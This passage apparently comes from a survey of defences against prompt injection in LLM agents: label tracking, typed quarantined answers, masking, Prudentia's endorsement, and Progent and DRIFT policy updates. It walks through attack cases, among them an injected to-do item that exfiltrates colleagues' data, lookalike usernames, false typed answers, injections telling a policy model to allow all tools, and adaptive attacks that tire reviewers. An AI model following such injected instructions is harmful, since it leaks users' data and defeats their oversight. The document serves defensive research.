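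A fixed plan can confine the problem to the branch or loop where it arises. In *SPA*, the planner writes the plan first. A program-counter label then records which data decided the current branch or loop, and every step inside inherits that label. A replanning agent has no branch that ends, and *Trident* argues that accurate labels would make such an agent stall within a few steps.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that when a call fails because the agent's context is not trusted enough, no sequence of further reads can unblock it. Unblocking it requires something outside the ordinary label rules, such as a person approving that one call or a trusted program cleaning the data.

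Dividing the work among several agents only partly limits the spread of labels. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents without running any language model. Some tool calls introduced sensitive data, and any agent that received it kept the sensitive label from then on. Fewer calls became sensitive when agents could communicate directly rather than through other agents. When 4 of a task's 20 calls introduced sensitive data, sending everything through a central agent raised the share of calls that became sensitive by about 5 percentage points compared with an ideal network. Giving all the sensitive tools to the same few agents also reduced the spread. But labels spread even in the ideal network, and the researchers concluded that systems need some way to lower them. The simulations covered only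 confidentiality, but integrity labels spread by the same joins.

Another approach is to read untrusted data in a temporary context. APPA's agent can start a child copy of itself, which reads the data, takes on its taint and returns an answer in a fixed form, while the parent keeps its old label. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) similarly uses nested agent calls, whose labelled output raises the outer agent's label only if the outer agent reads it. Unlike a quarantined model, the inner agent can use tools, within the limits set by its own label.

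In tests of APPA, no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and the system completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks. But Kravchenko and colleagues point out that a hijacked child can still return a false answer in the right format. Whoever deploys the system has to decide when to trust a child's answer.

### Trusting an answer because it is small

FIDES offers one basis for that decision by adding types to its labels. The types form a lattice ordered by how much information they can carry:

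$$\text{bool} \sqsubseteq \text{enum}[\text{a}, \text{b}, \text{c}] \sqsubseteq \text{string}.$$

A Boolean is either true or false, an enumeration is one item from a fixed list, and a string is text of any length. A full label is a pair $(\ell, \mu)$ of a security label $\ell$ and a type $\mu$, and FIDES joins each part separately. An answer about whether an email asks for a meeting is still untrusted, but its label also marks it as a Boolean. A policy can then endorse untrusted Booleans for use in consequential decisions while rejecting untrusted strings.

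This limits how much an attacker can choose. Suppose the planner's next action is $F(h, a)$, where $h$ is the trusted conversation and $a$ is the true-or-false answer. With everything else fixed, an attacker can produce only $F(h, \text{true})$ or $F(h, \text{false})$. The planner wrote the question, so neither action can contain an instruction or an address that the attacker made up.

But one of those two outcomes may be what the attacker wants. In the meeting example, an attacker can send the user an email that makes the answer "yes" and supplies the event details that the next query extracts. The user then gets a calendar entry containing a phishing link. An attacker could also make the answer "no", which would hide a genuine request made in one of the other emails.

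The types also don't record how many answers a planner has read. The join of two Booleans is a Boolean, so a planner that has read ten yes-or-no answers has the same label as one that has read only one. But an attacker who controls all ten answers can choose among as many as $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ continuations. *Trident* addresses this with a single budget for all the answers together.

### Agents built around typed answers

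Costa and colleagues described typed answers but left constrained decoding out of their experiments, because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, did test the idea. Their quarantined agent can return only integers, decimal numbers, Booleans and items from a list that the developer has checked, or short collections of these. They built three agents whose planners need information from untrusted text:

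- A shopping agent considers product reviews, which may contain injections. The quarantined agent gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The planner sees the median scores and the number of reviews.
- A calendar agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined agent turns the other person's messages into a list of suggested times, each chosen from a fixed set of slots.
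- A bug-fixing agent works from a public bug report. The quarantined agent returns the type of bug and the places in the code that look suspicious, as file and line numbers. A planner that has seen only this information and a clean copy of the code writes three possible plans. A judge that has read the report then returns the number of the best one.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed answers | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, typed answers |
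|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and calendar agents lost no performance, because scores and time slots contain nearly all the information the planner needs. Bug reports contain explanations that don't fit into such categories, so the bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes. Even so, its 45% success rate is good for a task that fixed plans handle badly. But the researchers had to test many versions of the bug-fixing schema, and a developer would have to do this again for each new kind of task.

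Jacob and colleagues say that integers cannot carry instructions because they contain no text. This assumption is safe for a score from 0 to 10, but an integer of unlimited size can encode a text of any length, although the planner would have to decode it. Sometimes the attacker also just wants to change the number itself, such as a bank account number. Their threat model excludes false information, so the zeros in the table do not cover attacks that change a number in this way.

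### Masking parts of a web page

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser agent whose planner chooses its questions as it goes. Unlike CaMeL-NOVA, the agent sees each page before deciding what to do. Before it sees the page, the browser replaces untrusted parts, such as reviews and usernames, with labelled placeholders. The planner still sees the menus, buttons and layout.

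The planner learns about a hidden part by asking a quarantined model a question and specifying the type of answer. The type can be a Boolean, a number within a stated range, a date or one of at most ten options. The planner can ask about each part at most five times per task. The quarantined model starts afresh for every question, so an injection in one review cannot affect how it reads another.

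On 100 tasks across ten websites that the researchers built, the masked agents completed about as many tasks as unmasked ones and cost between 1.05 and 1.84 times as much. They also did nearly as well on tasks in GitLab, a real site for software projects. Four of the 41 kinds of GitLab task were impossible with typed answers because they required free text such as a contributor's name or email address. When the researchers let the agent request text and had a user approve it, the agent regained the lost performance.

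The design assumes that the website's owner is honest and marks which parts of a page come from outsiders. The researchers did this by hand with only 15 to 30 rules per site. They also had a language model write the rules from the page's structure, with all the text removed. It missed none of the untrusted kinds of content on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking and 8.5% on GitLab. Such mistakes can let attacks through. With correct masking, no attacks on a Claude Sonnet 4 agent succeeded, but 6% did when the researchers left a single untrusted element visible. Without a defence, 17% succeeded.

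In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played an attacker who could make the quarantined model return any answer of the right type. Most of the attacks it found only made the agent fail, for example by reporting that a successful action had failed, but two were more serious.

In one, the user asks the agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are hidden, so the agent goes down the list asking whether each one is "dotfiles" and acts on the first "yes". An attacker who has planted a project near the top of the list can cause a false "yes", which leads the agent to invite Marko to the wrong project. In the other, the agent should add a user called `stefan01`. The attacker registers a similar username that appears in the same search, and the agent adds the attacker instead.

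Both attacks require the attacker to guess the task and fit the injection into a short name. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about every candidate before acting and treating more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering. This would catch both attacks if the genuine item also gets a "yes". However, a policy on whom the agent may add or invite would be a better general defence.

### What explicit secrecy guarantees

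Costa and colleagues call the formal property that label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy. They state it for confidentiality. Let $d$ be everything the tools can read or write, and write $d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2$ if two such collections of data contain the same public information, whatever their secrets. A run starting from $d_1$ makes some sequence of tool calls, and $g$ stands for the combined effect of exactly those calls on the data. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every $d_1$, every full or partial run from it with effect $g$, and every $d_2$,

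$$d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{\mathbf{L}} g(d_2).$$

In other words, if the same calls run on data with different secrets, the public results must be the same.

Explicit secrecy does not cover what someone can infer from which calls the agent makes. Suppose an agent reads a confidential sales figure and invites the sales team to a meeting only if the figure is low. The invitation contains no secret, and the call has the same public effect whatever the figure is, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy. But anyone who sees the invitation learns that sales are low. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) calls this implicit propagation, where data control an agent's decision without appearing in the output. The definition also does not cover timing and the size of network messages.

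Explicit secrecy is weaker than FIDES's own checks in another way. In the paper's formal model, $g$ keeps each argument as it was in the original run, even if the planner copied it from a secret. If the planner reads a password and types it into an email, $g$ sends that same text whatever the password is, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy. The confidentiality policy blocks such an email.

Costa and colleagues considered noninterference, a stronger property that covers implicit flows, but rejected it as too restrictive. Under noninterference, an agent that had read anything secret could no longer use any tool that might change public data.

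Implicit flows affect integrity too. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. In a run with every message and channel name hidden, the planner requested the messages in each channel, found that one returned an empty list, and added Alice to it, referring to the channel only by its handle. The planner saw no untrusted text, but anyone who could post in the channels could have changed which one it chose.

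### The 2025 results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. The table shows the average share of tasks completed across AgentDojo's four environments when there were no attacks.

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 41.9% | 44.4% |
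| FIDES with policy checks | 50.0% | 60.8% |

The paper reports that, with policy checks on for both agents, FIDES's task completion rate is 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1. The model's abilities clearly matter, since GPT-4o often confused handles or forgot to use `query_llm`. It did worse with FIDES than with the ordinary agent in the travel environment, where the policies allow many actions even after the agent has read untrusted data.

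The paper also reports that hiding data reduced task completion by only 6.3% with o1 when the policy checks were off. With GPT-4o, the drop was 23.7 percentage points. An agent that needs its policies for security has to keep the checks on. With them on, FIDES completed fewer tasks than an undefended agent, by about 23 percentage points with o1 and 34 with GPT-4o.

FIDES relies on its policies to stop attacks. In tests with GPT-4o, 21 injections succeeded without the policies, because nothing stopped the planner from inspecting a malicious text and following it. With the policies, AgentDojo counted three successes, but the researchers checked these by hand and excluded them all, leaving none. In some such cases, the benchmark had counted a call that the policy blocked. In others, the injection only changed text, such as a hotel recommendation, and FIDES does not try to prevent such changes.

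These policies were looser than the one described earlier for consequential actions. For payments and many other tools, they checked whether the planner had made the call in a trusted context but ignored the labels of the arguments. If the planner in the caterer case had the quarantined model extract the account number and then paid that account through a handle, these policies would allow the payment even if the account was the attacker's. The result therefore provides little evidence about attacks on data flow. It also provides little evidence about data-dependent tasks, which are rare in AgentDojo's workspace and travel environments.

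FIDES also doesn't give its planner the policies, so the planner may inspect a hidden result and only then find that it can no longer act. A successor, Prudentia, described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), gives the planner the policies.

### Related designs: f-secure and PFI

An earlier system, f-secure, also combined labels with an isolated planner. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) describes it as a trusted planner that writes structured steps and an untrusted part that carries them out and returns references instead of data. Because the planner has no access to the data's contents, it cannot base a decision on them even if the user wants it to. Costa and colleagues add that, despite a formal proof, the implementation still lets untrusted data influence plans through implicit flows.

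*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) introduced PFI, which is closer to FIDES. It also hides untrusted results behind handles and sends questions about them to a separate model. That model can have its own tools, but only with restricted access, such as permission to search the web but not to read the user's files. On AgentDojo, PFI completed 55.67% of tasks securely, compared with 27.84% for an ordinary agent, and no attack on PFI succeeded.

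FIDES and PFI differ mainly in how untrusted data can reach the planner. FIDES can endorse an answer because its type is small. PFI can pass on free text, such as a set of installation instructions, but only if the planner requests it and the user approves. The user sees the text, where it came from and how the agent will use it. PFI also requires the user's approval before it uses untrusted data in a sensitive action or in its final answer. Kim and colleagues let users trust a source permanently because the most cautious settings would produce so many alerts that the agent would be much less useful.

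## Asking a person to vouch for untrusted data: Prudentia

When FIDES blocks a call because the planner has read an untrusted email, a person can still approve it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, by Aashish Kolluri, Rishi Sharma and colleagues, presents Prudentia, an agent designed to need this help as rarely as possible. Prudentia runs on the FIDES code and keeps the same labels and policy checks. It differs in the information its planner has about those checks and in what the planner can ask the user.

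### What changes for the planner

Prudentia gives the planner instructions for tracking its own label and includes each tool's policy in the tool's description. Some tools always run. Others, which this section calls restricted, run without approval only while the planner's context is trusted. The planner can therefore work out in advance which calls will fail if it reads an email first.

Before opening a handle, the planner must call a `plan` tool and explain why it can't just pass the handle on or question the quarantined model. It also lists the restricted calls it expects to make afterwards. It then has two ways to open the handle:

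- It can ask the user to endorse the content. If the user agrees, the system relabels the content from $\mathbf{U}$ to $\mathbf{T}$, and the planner reads it without becoming tainted.
- It can accept the taint. Every later restricted call then needs the user's approval. The system also opens all the other handles.

Under its instructions, the planner should ask for endorsement if it expects to make more than one restricted call, and otherwise accept the taint. In one AgentDojo run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. Neither required a restricted call, so the planner opened the calendar entries and the email without endorsement and finished the task without consulting anyone.

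Apart from the `plan` tool and the endorsement option, these changes are all in the planner's prompt. A planner that follows the instructions badly will interrupt the user more often or fail more tasks, but it can't make a forbidden call without the user's agreement.

The isolation has one small gap. If the quarantined model can't answer a question, it returns a fixed request for more information, which the planner receives as trusted text. An injection could trigger that request and make the planner more likely to open the email.

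### One endorsement or ten approvals

Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless but untrusted email containing a ten-item to-do list, where each item needs a restricted call. The planner has to read the list to know what to do. If it accepts the taint, the user has to approve all ten calls, whereas if the user endorses the email, the planner can make them without asking again.

Suppose an attacker inserted the seventh item, an instruction to email a list of colleagues' dietary and access needs to an outside address. With separate approvals, the user is asked about that email and can refuse it while allowing the other nine actions. With endorsement, the user must accept or refuse the whole text before the agent has proposed any action. If the user misses the seventh item and accepts, the injected instruction becomes trusted, and the policy allows the call because the planner's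 context is still trusted. If the user spots it and refuses, the nine genuine items are held up too, unless the planner falls back on separate approvals.

The endorsement also weakens the protection for confidential data. Under the policies in these tests, a tool may send data out if the recipients are allowed to read it or if the planner made the decision in a trusted context. Endorsing the email keeps the context trusted, so the agent can send the list to someone who has no right to read it. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let the planner ask to declassify data (lower its confidentiality label) because they thought users should judge such disclosures one call at a time. But a mistaken endorsement can allow the same disclosure without that judgement.

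An endorsement applies only to the handles the planner names, so if the seventh item is to follow instructions on a web page, the page still arrives with its own untrusted label.

### Counting how often the agent needs a person

Kolluri and colleagues propose two metrics for comparing agents by how much human help they need. HITL stands for "human in the loop". Let $\tau_i$ be the agent's run on task $i$, let $S_i$ be the set of action sequences that complete the task, and let $v(\tau_i)$ be the number of calls in the run that break the policy and so need a person. For Prudentia, a request for endorsement also costs one intervention. The HITL load is the total for all successful runs:

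$$\text{HITL load} = \sum_{i\,:\,\tau_i \in S_i} v(\tau_i).$$

The other metric, TCR@$k$, is the task completion rate when the agent may use at most $k$ interventions per task. For $n$ tasks,

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, i : \tau_i \in S_i \text{ and } v(\tau_i) \le k \,\}\bigr|.$$

The following runs are invented to show how the metrics work. One planner always accepts taint, and the other can ask for endorsement.

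| Invented task | Always accepts taint | Can ask for endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Forward an email | Completed, 0 interventions | Completed, 0 interventions |
| Summarise the calendar | Completed, 0 | Completed, 0 |
| Create an event if an email asks for one | Completed, 1 | Completed, 1 |
| Carry out a ten-item to-do list | Completed, 10 | Completed, 1 |
| Sort out a disputed bill | Failed, 6 | Failed, 2 |

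The first planner's HITL load is $0 + 0 + 1 + 10 = 11$, and the second's is $0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2$. Both have a TCR@0 of 2/5, or 40%. With one intervention allowed per task, the first completes 60% of tasks and the second 80%. With no limit on interventions, both complete 80%.

Failed runs add nothing to the load because, Kolluri and colleagues argue, a real user would soon stop an agent that kept attempting blocked actions. An agent can therefore get a lower load by failing difficult tasks. If the first planner had failed the to-do list task, its load would have been 1 instead of 11. The load therefore makes sense only alongside the completion rate.

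The metrics also change the comparison between defended and undefended agents. Earlier tests, including the FIDES tests, compared a defended agent that could never ask for help with an undefended agent that could act freely. Kolluri and colleagues argue that products often require approval for consequential actions, so a fair comparison should count those approvals too.

### Results on AgentDojo

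In the AgentDojo tests, the ordinary agent asks a person before every consequential call. FIDES asks only when a call fails the policy check, and Prudentia also asks when its planner requests an endorsement. The table shows averages over five repetitions, and the load is the total across the benchmark.

| Model | TCR@0, ordinary | TCR@0, FIDES | TCR@0, Prudentia | HITL load, ordinary | HITL load, FIDES | HITL load, Prudentia |
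|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 50.3% | 42.5% | 59.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 24.3% | 50.1% | 59.1% | 48.2 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 32.8% | 53.2% | 59.4% | 48.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 57.1% | 72.7% | 52.0 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

The paper's headline figures are that Prudentia completes up to 9% more tasks than FIDES with no human intervention and cuts the HITL load by up to 1.9 times. The 9% is a difference in percentage points, measured with o3-mini, and the 1.9 comes from o4-mini. The gains with GPT-5 are much larger, at 15.6 percentage points and a load 5.7 times lower. Labels help even when no data is hidden. Adding only labels and policy checks to the ordinary o3-mini agent cut its load from 48.2 to 32.4, and it completed just as many tasks.

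With GPT-4o, the only non-reasoning model of the four, Prudentia did worse than FIDES on both measures in the table. But it completed more tasks when allowed one intervention per task (58.4% against 54.6%). GPT-4o had already struggled with handles in FIDES, and Prudentia also gives it labels and policies to track.

The improvement in TCR@0 comes from planning around the policies, not from endorsement, since every endorsement counts as an intervention. On data-independent tasks, Prudentia's TCR@0 was up to 25% higher than that of FIDES, because its planner was less likely to open a handle unnecessarily. The choice between endorsement and approval matters for data-dependent tasks, where Prudentia reduced the load by a factor of up to 2.5. With GPT-4o, the extra planning brought the average cost of a task to between 3.9 and 6.3 US cents, depending on the environment, roughly twice as much as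 with FIDES.

### Why WASP is the easier test

On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, Prudentia had a HITL load of zero with all four models tested, and no attack on it succeeded. The ordinary agent averaged 1.00 to 3.65 approvals per task, and attacks diverted it in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent in every comparison. With o3-mini on the Reddit site, Prudentia completed 58.3% of tasks, while the ordinary agent, which was often confused by the injected text, completed 25.0%.

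But WASP has only two kinds of user task, posting a comment and upvoting a post. Both are data-independent, because the planner can find the comment box or the upvote button without reading what anyone has written. It therefore never has to open a handle or ask for an endorsement. Kolluri and colleagues left FIDES out of the results because they expected it to do about as well. The zero load on WASP is good evidence for hiding untrusted text, but WASP doesn't test whether users can safely endorse that text.

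### Whether people catch the attack

Willison's objection that people soon approve things without reading them applies to endorsement too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

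The decline supports asking less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling a reviewer who tires. In that model, a system that asks about more actions can be less safe. A person may therefore consider a single endorsement more carefully than the last of ten approvals. But the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

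Fewer prompts don't always lead to better decisions, either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task, for example by reading private messages. Those who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these extra actions. Others set standing rules first and saw 40% fewer prompts, yet they approved 66.8% of the extra actions they were asked about. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because people's own rules determined which prompts they saw. Some may also have wanted the extra help, since nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

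Careful users may still be unable to judge the content. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents they had compromised, in some cases through hidden text in documents such as CVs. With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything wrong. An alert that interrupted the task raised this to 25.0%, and technical experts did no better than other participants. Participants were judging the agent's work and had not been asked to vouch for a document. A prompt that displayed the hidden text might have helped them, but it would help much less with the caterer's new bank details, which look normal.

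Attackers can also tailor their text to the reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. An attacker who expects an endorsement prompt could make the seventh item look as routine as the other nine.

Kolluri and colleagues didn't test any of this. They measured HITL load and TCR@$k$ on runs without attacks and assumed that the user would approve every request in a successful run. For attacks, they assumed that the user would review and stop any harmful call. Their results show how often Prudentia would interrupt a cooperative user when nothing is wrong, but not how often a user would endorse a malicious email. Someone who clicked "yes" every time would produce the same scores as a perfect reviewer. HITL load also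 counts endorsing a whole email as one intervention, the same as approving a single call, although a mistaken endorsement can do far more damage.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds the same trade-off in products. Every method they use to reduce approval fatigue either widens what the system trusts, as endorsement does, or relies on a separate protection such as a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what the agent can affect. Alternatively, the user could approve a whole plan at once. For the to-do list, a single prompt would show all ten proposed actions, and the user could see that one of them is an email to the outside address. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, although many of the plan rejections may reflect a preference for a different approach.

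Better prompts could help too. Prudentia's policy checks determine when a call needs approval, so an attacker can't switch the prompt off. But Kolluri and colleagues left prompt design to future work. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests showing users where untrusted data came from and who would receive any data the agent shares. That could expose a line a stranger had added to the caterer's email. But if the attacker had taken over the caterer's own account, the prompt would show the right sender, and the user would have to phone the caterer to check the bank details.

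## Letting a model revise the plan or the policy: Progent, DRIFT and the case for constrained judges

Prudentia has a person decide whether untrusted text may influence what the agent does next. Progent and DRIFT, two designs from 2025, leave more of that decision to language models. In both, a model writes rules from the user's request alone, and the rules can change as results arrive. The agent reads those results itself, so neither design isolates the planner. Both rely on limiting which tool calls can run for protection.

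### How Progent updates its policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a list of rules about tool names and arguments. A rule might allow `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is `alice`. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the list, blocks any call that no rule allows, and returns the reason so that the agent can try something else.

A model writes the first policy after reading the request and the tool descriptions. After each tool call, the policy can change in three steps:

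1. A model decides whether the call might require a new policy. It sees the request, the tools and the call, but not the result.
2. If the answer is yes, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. If the new one allows nothing that the old one blocked, it counts as a narrowing and takes effect immediately. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval.

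The solver tests whether $A(P') \subseteq A(P)$, where $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the current policy $P$ allows and $P'$ is the proposed policy. The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow between approvals, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email headed "TODOs for the week". The first policy allows only a search for that email. The table shows what happens next.

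| Result the agent reads | Proposed change | Solver's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The email asks for a summary of recent emails on the user's Slack | Allow reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Expansion, needs approval |
| The user's Slack name is `alice` | Allow Slack messages only to `alice` | Narrowing, automatic |
| Recent emails, one with an injected request to forward the inbox to a stranger | None, or allow `send_email` if the injection fools the model | No change, or an expansion that needs approval |

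If the approver refuses the last expansion, the software blocks the stolen inbox from leaving, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

The model that proposes the new policy reads the tool result in full. Xiang and colleagues criticise Progent for this, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which describes an earlier version, warns that hostile results could loosen the policy during an update. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but it can't determine whether an expansion is legitimate. Permission to post on Slack and permission to forward the inbox are both expansions prompted by an email, and somebody still has to decide which is legitimate.

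Automatic narrowing carries a smaller risk. Suppose the approver has allowed Slack messages to anyone, and an attacker can falsify the result that gives the user's Slack name. The model might then restrict messages to the attacker's name. The solver would accept this restriction because messages to the attacker were already allowed. The policy would then block messages to the correct recipient.

### What the Progent results measure

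With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another set of simulated tasks and injections, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent.

In these runs, the system automatically approved every expansion of the policy to simulate a careless user. This was a hard test for the policy model, but monotonic confinement contributed nothing to the result because the policy could grow whenever the model proposed it. Most of the protection came from the first policy. When Shi and colleagues kept that policy fixed for the whole task, attack success was already down to 2.5%.

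Refusing every expansion was the most secure of the automatic settings. A human reviewer brought attack success to 0%, but the researchers assumed that this reviewer would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject any malicious address. The experiments on approval prompts described earlier give little reason to expect ordinary users to do the same.

Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. This figure is probably low because the researchers had allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in advance, and because, as Xiang and colleagues note, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning or a policy update. An agent that mainly carried out requests from emails would need approval far more often.

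Shi and colleagues also attacked the policy model directly and again approved everything it proposed. In one injection they told the model to allow all tools if it was updating a policy, and in another they asked it to permit whatever the attack needed. For a third attack, they used an automated search to find effective injections. All three raised attack success only slightly.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in both roles. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An injection that presented the malicious action as a routine, pre-authorised step succeeded even less often, at 2.6%. The researchers suspect that the polite wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the lower rate may reflect the weakness of the attack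 more than the strength of the defence. Under attack, Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### How DRIFT revises its plan

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, hand the approval decision to a model but keep tool results away from it. The system has four parts:

- Before the agent reads anything, a planner model lists the functions the request should need, in order, with a checklist of arguments for each.
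- If the agent later requests a function that isn't in the plan, the system checks whether a model has classed that function as Read, Write or Execute. Read functions run automatically.
- For the other two classes, a judge model sees the user's request, the planned list of functions and the actual list. It answers yes or no to whether the agent is still working on the user's task. A yes adds the function to the plan. A no refers the matter to the user, which the tests counted as a refusal.
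- A filter model, the "injection isolator", reads each tool result and lists any instructions that conflict with the request. Ordinary software masks them before the result reaches the agent.

For the to-do request, the plan might contain only the email search. Reading the inbox would then go ahead automatically because it uses a Read function. When the agent tries to post the summary, the judge sees that `send_slack_msg` has been added to the list of functions. It has to decide whether that fits a request to carry out somebody's to-do list without seeing what the to-do list says.

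An attacker can still influence this decision, because the judge's list of functions comes from an agent that has read the filtered email. The judge also can't tell who would receive a message, because its prompt includes function names but no recipients. Suppose the caterer's email asks the agent to confirm next month's headcount by email. The prompt lists the same added `send_email` whether the agent is confirming the headcount or sending the attendee list to a stranger, so the judge has to approve both or neither.

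Letting every Read function through is risky too. Fetching a web page only reads data, but the agent can leak a secret by putting it in the page's address.

The researchers measured the effect of each part on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini.

| Parts in use | Tasks completed without attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan and judge | 58.5% | 5.4% |
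| Plan, judge and filter | 57.3% | 1.4% |
| Filter only | 61.5% | 9.0% |

The judge recovered about three quarters of the performance that the fixed plan had lost, but attack success more than doubled. The low final attack success rate therefore depends on the filter, which is a model that reads raw hostile text. The filter can also catch injections that plans and policies miss, those that change only the agent's final answer.

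Li and colleagues also selected six AgentDojo tasks in which the real instructions are in external data, like the to-do email. The undefended agent completed 25.7% of these, DRIFT completed 17.8%, and CaMeL completed none. A judge that can revise the plan makes some of these tasks possible.

With GPT-4o, DRIFT and Progent performed about equally well on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 9.4% of the time against Progent and 1.4% against DRIFT. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that Progent's model has to write a new policy, which is harder than answering a yes-or-no question, as DRIFT's model does. That may explain part of the gap, but their table shows that attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against DRIFT without its filter, so the filter accounts for about half of it.

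### Attacks that adapt to the defence

DRIFT tests adaptive attacks only against its filter, which it treats as the only part an attacker could target. Attack success rose from 1.4% to 2.1% when an injection told the filter there was nothing to find, and to 2.0% with an automated search.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked the whole system. A strong model rewrote an injection over six rounds. It was given only how often each earlier version had succeeded, not which defence was in use. The table gives results on three of AgentDojo's four environments.

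| Agent model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, DRIFT | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, Progent | Tasks completed, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 7.7% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 77.2% | 73.7% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 3.6% | 9.0% | 63.2% | 57.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% | 4.6% | 2.8% | 89.5% | 78.9% | 59.6% |
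| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% | 45.6% |

Both defences held up far better than most filters in the same study. But with every model, the adaptive attack succeeded against DRIFT more than twice as often as AgentDojo's standard attack, which Ma and colleagues link to DRIFT's use of a model to detect injections. The attack success rate against Progent changed less, rising with three models and falling slightly with two. With Claude Haiku 4.5, DRIFT reduced performance by 25 percentage points and added almost no security. A determined attacker could probably do better against both defences, because the researchers tuned their injections against a cheaper helper model than the one in the final tests.

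Progent has a weakness that is easy to miss in its results: the few AgentDojo tasks in which the user leaves the choice of action entirely to external content. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the standard attack succeeded in 1 of the 24 attacked runs of these tasks and the adaptive attack in 5. The other models did better, but Ma and colleagues point out that both defences often allow only read-only tools for such requests. This blocks the action the user wanted as well as the attacker's.

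### The case for constrained judges

Xiang and colleagues argue that agents need designs of this kind, but with stricter limits on what the deciding model reads. They first argue that both plans and policies have to change during a task. Besides the broken billing interface and the failing software tests, they give examples of fixed policies failing. In one, a user asks an agent to pay Joe back for flowers from a particular shop, and the agent looks up the price online. A policy that restricts only who gets paid will allow any amount, including one from a page an attacker has edited. A policy can also be too strict. An agent investigating a crash may discover halfway through that the evidence is in a log file that nobody thought to let it read.

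*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) points out that when a sound policy is fixed in advance, an attacker can at most steer the agent among actions the policy already allows, much as with a fixed plan. But an attacker who can influence policy updates may be able to add new actions.

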